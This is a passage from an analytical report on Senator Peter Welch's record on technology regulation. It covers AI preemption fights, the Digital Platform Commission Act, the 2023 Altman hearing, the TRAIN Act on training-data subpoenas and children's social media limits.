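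On 7 January 2026, Welch joined Ed Markey of Massachusetts and nine other senators in introducing the States' Right to Regulate AI Act, which would block the administration from carrying out the order. They also filed it as an amendment to a spending bill. Welch's support for the act is better evidence of his views than the 99 to 1 vote, because few senators signed on. In *Welch Joins Legislation to Block Trump's Illegal Executive Order* (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2026), he said the order threatened consumers by "tying states' hands", and that Congress should reverse it and then work on "commonsense policies at the federal level". The act had not passed by March, when Markey was still urging Congress to take it up.

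Later proposals combined preemption with federal rules, as the 2015 bill had. In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that for three years would override state laws on developing AI models, but not state laws on using them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that large developers would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks and could be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules.

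In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Welch does not appear to have commented publicly on either draft. He had left the Commerce Committee, whose chair, Cruz, was one of the negotiators.

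### Whether the positions conflict

In 2015 Welch sponsored a bill to replace the laws of 47 states with a federal standard, and in 2026 he accused Trump of tying states' hands. These positions are compatible because the moratorium and the executive order, unlike the bill, offered consumers no federal protection in place of state laws. Trump also issued the order without Congress, which is a separate reason to oppose it. In his January statement, Welch looked forward to federal policy.

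It is unclear whether Welch would support a weak federal standard. He sponsored one in 2015, then voted against it after amendments weakened it further. The vote is better evidence of what he would accept, but the sponsorship shows that he will negotiate over preemption even when most of his party objects.

His argument about borders is also stronger for AI development than it was for data breaches. A company can follow each customer's state law when it sends breach notices, but it usually trains one model for the whole country. Welch might therefore accept the June draft's division between developing models and using them. His support for Markey's act does not rule this out, since Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat who also cosponsored it, was negotiating the Senate draft with Cruz by September.

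Critics of the June draft disliked both the ceiling and how long it would last. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said of a similar clause in a later bill that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In November Trahan proposed a floor instead, which would let stronger state laws stand. That would fit both Welch's defence of the states and his wish for a federal policy, much as Eshoo's amendment could have done in 2015. But companies would still face different rules in the stricter states, which was the patchwork Welch's own bill had tried to end.

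## Proposals for a federal technology regulator and for disclosure of AI training data

The 2015 data security bill relied on an existing agency, the FTC, but by 2022 Welch wanted Congress to create a new regulator for technology companies. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act in the Senate on 12 May 2022, and Welch introduced its House counterpart, H.R. 7858, on 19 May. The House sent Welch's bill to three committees the same day, and it went no further. LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022* (2022) lists him as the bill's only sponsor.

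In his announcement, which Vote Smart reproduces, Welch said that Congress had taken a hands-off approach to large technology companies for too long. He modeled his proposed regulator on the FCC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

### Five commissioners and a council

The president would appoint the Digital Platform Commission's five commissioners to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and choose one of them as chair. Hendrix (2022), in *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate*, described this structure when Bennet first introduced the bill. The U.S. Senate's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), which Bennet and Welch introduced a year later, has the same structure. Under the 2023 bill, no more than three commissioners could belong to the same party, and none could own shares in a company with a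 significant stake in the commission's work.

The commission could write binding rules for platforms, demand information from them, and order them to stop a practice or compensate its victims. It could fine a platform that knowingly broke the law up to 15% of its worldwide revenue for the previous year. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which overlaps with the bill, caps fines at 6%. People who thought a platform had harmed them could complain to the commission or sue, and state attorneys general could sue for their residents. Unlike the 2015 bill, this one had no general clause overriding state law.

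An 18-member Code Council would draft technical standards and codes of conduct for the commission to accept, change or reject. Six members would come from platforms, six from public-interest groups and academia, and six would be technical experts. The council would spend 180 to 360 days on a proposal, and the commission would then take public comments for 45 to 90 days. A code would therefore take at least seven months, which was slow for a bill meant to keep up with technology. The commission could, however, write rules without the council.

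"Systemically important" platforms would face extra rules. A platform would qualify if it was open to the public, had significant engagement among users, did most of its business across state or national borders, and had a large national effect on the economy, society or politics. The commissioners would define that effect, considering factors such as market power, daily users and influence over the news. They could require annual reports, with a penalty of $10,000 a day for the first 30 days a report was late. If one of these platforms was involved in a merger, the FTC and the Justice Department would have to give "substantial weight" to the commission's advice, and could block the deal even if it broke no antitrust law.

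The bill authorised $100 million for the 2023 fiscal year, rising in steps to $500 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The FTC, which covers most of the economy, had a budget of about $430 million in 2023. Bennet and Welch seem to have carried the schedule over from the 2022 version, since the 2023 fiscal year had less than five months left when they introduced the new one.

### What the 2023 version added

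Bennet and Welch, by then both senators, introduced the new version as S. 1671 on 18 May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. According to Nextgov's *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency*, they widened the definition of a digital platform to include services offering content "primarily generated by algorithmic processes". They also made clear that an algorithmic process could be one that generated content or made decisions, according to *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

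The bill gave the commission 180 days, once the Senate had confirmed three commissioners, to decide whether to require audits and public risk assessments for systemically important platforms. Akin Gump also describes these as new requirements for certain platforms, which overstates the bill.

The provisions on children were firmer. They required the commission, within the same 180 days, to adopt an "age-appropriate design code" that would set privacy standards and prohibit certain design features, and to start work on standards for verifying users' ages. Britain and California already had such design codes, according to Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023).

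The bill might not have covered much of the AI industry. The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2023), from the Office of Senator Michael Bennet, defines a platform as a service that connects users with one another or with goods and services, which would include a chatbot that a person uses alone. The bill itself has "and" where the summary has "or", so on a literal reading a platform must do both, which would exclude such a chatbot. Even if a court read the definition more broadly, the chatbot's maker would probably escape the rules for systemically important platforms, including any on audits, because chatbot users have little engagement with each other. The additions suited AI inside a social network better than a company like OpenAI.

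### The hearing of May 2023

Two days before the bill's reintroduction, a Judiciary subcommittee heard testimony about AI from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. Welch was on the full committee but not the subcommittee, so he attended as a guest and spoke last in the first round of questions. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

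Welch said that people were comparing AI to the printing press, that nobody knew what would happen, and that the witnesses all feared what bad actors would do without rules. His years in both chambers had convinced him that Congress could not keep up with the speed of technology. He considered the possible harms serious, listing threats to privacy, bias, intellectual property, safety and the economy. He saw disinformation as in many ways the biggest threat because it damages people's capacity to govern themselves. Earlier Congresses had set up independent commissions when railroads were running over farmers' interests and when Wall Street had no rules, and he thought AI and social media had reached the same point. "We absolutely have to have an agency," he said, though Congress would have to define and limit what it did.

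If Congress cannot keep up with technology, the law it writes to define the agency will also go out of date. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman who supported the bill, appeared on a panel with Welch and Bennet that October and cited his experience of running the FCC under a 1934 statute as a reason for a new agency, according to TechTarget's *Senators defend new federal agency for tackling big tech*. The bill addressed the risk of becoming outdated with broad wording, such as the aim of making algorithms "fair, transparent, and safe". That wording would last longer than detailed rules, but it would give five appointed officials a lot of discretion over how people communicate.

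Welch then asked the witnesses what could go wrong with an agency. Altman's first worry was that rules might slow American companies so much that China or another country made faster progress. He also said that a company like his could handle burdens that a small one could not, so the pressure should fall on the few companies in the lead. Marcus also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, and said the rules might then do little except keep small competitors out. Montgomery said that companies had to answer for the harm they were already causing, "agency or no agency".

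The bill dealt best with the burden on small firms, exempting small platform businesses and letting the commission exempt others by size, revenue or market share. Its protection against regulatory capture was more mixed, because the platforms would hold a third of the Code Council's seats and one of their representatives would chair it every other year. The bill also set no limit on the president's power to dismiss commissioners. That omission looks more serious since March 2025, when Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the FTC even though its statute limits such dismissals.

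After Welch had finished, Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, told the witnesses that if Congress created agencies without enough money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them". The bill directed the commission to favour computer scientists and similar experts when hiring, but AI companies pay their best researchers far more than any government salary.

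Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, expected any agency to end up controlled by the industry it regulated and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade. Welch's bill would have allowed both agency regulation and lawsuits, at least against the platforms it covered.

Welch ended his questions by saying, "You don't build a nuclear reactor without getting a license," and he thought an AI system should likewise need a licence and independent testing. Altman called this a great analogy. Welch's idea went well beyond S. 1671, which had no licensing system. He gave no threshold for which systems would need a licence, whereas Altman had earlier suggested licensing only models above a certain level of computing power or capability.

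Reactors are also easier to license than AI models, because each is large, stays in one place and changes slowly. Companies copy and update AI models constantly, so a regulator would have to decide which changes needed a new licence. Critics who blame safety rules for the cost of American reactors could use the same comparison to argue against Welch.

### The letter to Schumer, and what became of the bill

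TechTarget had named the lack of bipartisan support as one of the bill's obstacles. On 23 January 2024, Bennet, Welch and colleagues (2024) sent a bipartisan letter to Chuck Schumer, then majority leader. Its four signatories included Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. Graham and Warren had introduced their own bill for a digital regulator in July 2023, according to LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023). The letter asked for a new agency without choosing between the two bills.

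The four senators argued that separate laws on privacy, competition and online safety would leave gaps, and that it would be a mistake to fixate on AI and ignore the rest of the industry. They cited as precedents the Food and Drug Administration in 1906, the FCC in 1934 and the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958. The first example is weaker than it looks, because in 1906 Congress gave new powers to an existing bureau of the Agriculture Department, and that bureau was renamed the Food and Drug Administration only in the 1930s. An opponent could cite this as a reason to strengthen the FTC instead.

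Bennet and Welch answered that idea in a one-page case for the bill, *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, 2023). They argued that the FTC lacked expert staff, had to cover the whole economy and had mostly reacted to problems after they arose. Congress could fix much of this by giving the FTC more money and stronger powers to write rules, though a specialist agency would have fewer competing priorities.

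S. 1671 was referred to the Commerce Committee, the only action that LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) lists, and expired in January 2025. Neither sponsor appears to have reintroduced it. Republicans had taken control of the Senate, Welch had left the Commerce Committee, and in April 2025 Bennet announced a run for governor of Colorado, which would require him to leave the Senate if he won.

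Vermont's other senator, Bernie Sanders, has since proposed a much more drastic measure. In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, put forward the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

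Welch does not appear to have taken a public position on it. The approval requirement resembles the licence he described in 2023, but his own bill did not include a ban or a pause. He also wanted a bipartisan commission, whereas a federal department normally has a single secretary whom the president can dismiss at will.

### The TRAIN Act

In November 2024, ten months after signing a letter that dismissed "narrow legislative fixes", Welch introduced the TRAIN Act, a narrow bill that would help copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their work to train an AI model. He reintroduced it in July 2025 with Blackburn, Hawley and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. Chen (2026), writing for a Berkeley law journal, reports that Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a House version on 22 January 2026.

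The U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* would let copyright holders subpoena AI companies to find out whether their work was used as training data. If a songwriter in Burlington heard an AI music service produce a chorus very like one of hers, today she would normally have to sue before she could see any of the company's training data. Under the bill, she or someone acting for her would draft a subpoena and swear that she honestly believed the company had trained its model on her song and would use the answer only to protect her rights. If the papers were in order, a clerk at any federal district court would have to sign the subpoena, without a judge reviewing her evidence.

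The company would then have to give her copies of any of her works that it had used, or records that identified them with certainty. She could not ask about anyone else's songs and would have to keep what she received confidential.

If the company refused, a court could enforce the subpoena as it would any other. The refusal would also create a presumption that the company had copied her song, and the company would have to disprove it if she sued. But it could admit the copying and still argue that training was fair use, an exception that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted that argument in cases authors brought against Anthropic and Meta, though Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books.

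The songwriter could therefore prove that the company had used her song and still receive nothing. Welch said in *Welch Leads Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2025) that creators "should get compensated" when companies train on their work, but the bill gives them no right to payment.

The main objection concerns trade secrets. Developers often treat their datasets as proprietary, and Chen questions whether the bill's penalties for bad-faith requests would prevent strategic misuse. One songwriter's request would reveal little about how a company had assembled its data, but a publisher with a million songs could learn a good deal. Bad faith would be hard to prove because the bill requires only a sincere belief, even if it is unreasonable. The procedure is modeled on one in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, under which clerks issue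 subpoenas to identify people accused of online piracy. Those subpoenas usually produce a name and address, which are much less sensitive than training data.

Chen also expects higher costs, because developers would have to keep complete records of their training data. The bill does not require this, but its presumption of copying would push companies to do it. It is unclear what would happen to a company that truthfully answered that it had no record of a song. The bill has no exemption for small developers, so it could create the problem that Altman warned Welch about in 2023.

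Hawley's support for the TRAIN Act is consistent with his earlier preference for courts over an agency. The act needs no new budget and creates no commissioners for the industry to capture. But it helps only people who already suspect that a company has used their work and who can afford to act on what they learn. An agency could inspect a whole dataset on its own initiative and set rules before training began. Welch's AI CONSENT Act, from the previous Congress, would also have applied before training, by requiring online platforms to get people's express consent to train on their personal data.

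Neither chamber appears to have voted on the TRAIN Act, which will expire in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### Age limits for social media

Welch also cosponsored the Kids Off Social Media Act, led by Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz and Cruz. The bill would ban social media accounts for children under 13 and stop platforms from using personal data to recommend content to anyone under 17. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it. The Commerce Committee approved it in February 2025.

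Under S. 1671, the commissioners would have decided which design features were unsuitable for children. In the Kids Off Social Media Act, Congress makes that decision itself, which fits poorly with Welch's view that Congress cannot keep up with technology. The bill's limit on recommendations would probably have more effect than its ban on accounts for children under 13, because most large platforms already refuse those accounts in response to a 1998 privacy law that restricts the data they can collect from these children. Congress is also more likely to have to revise the limit on recommendations, since it depends on how platforms choose what to show people, while a minimum age goes out of date slowly.
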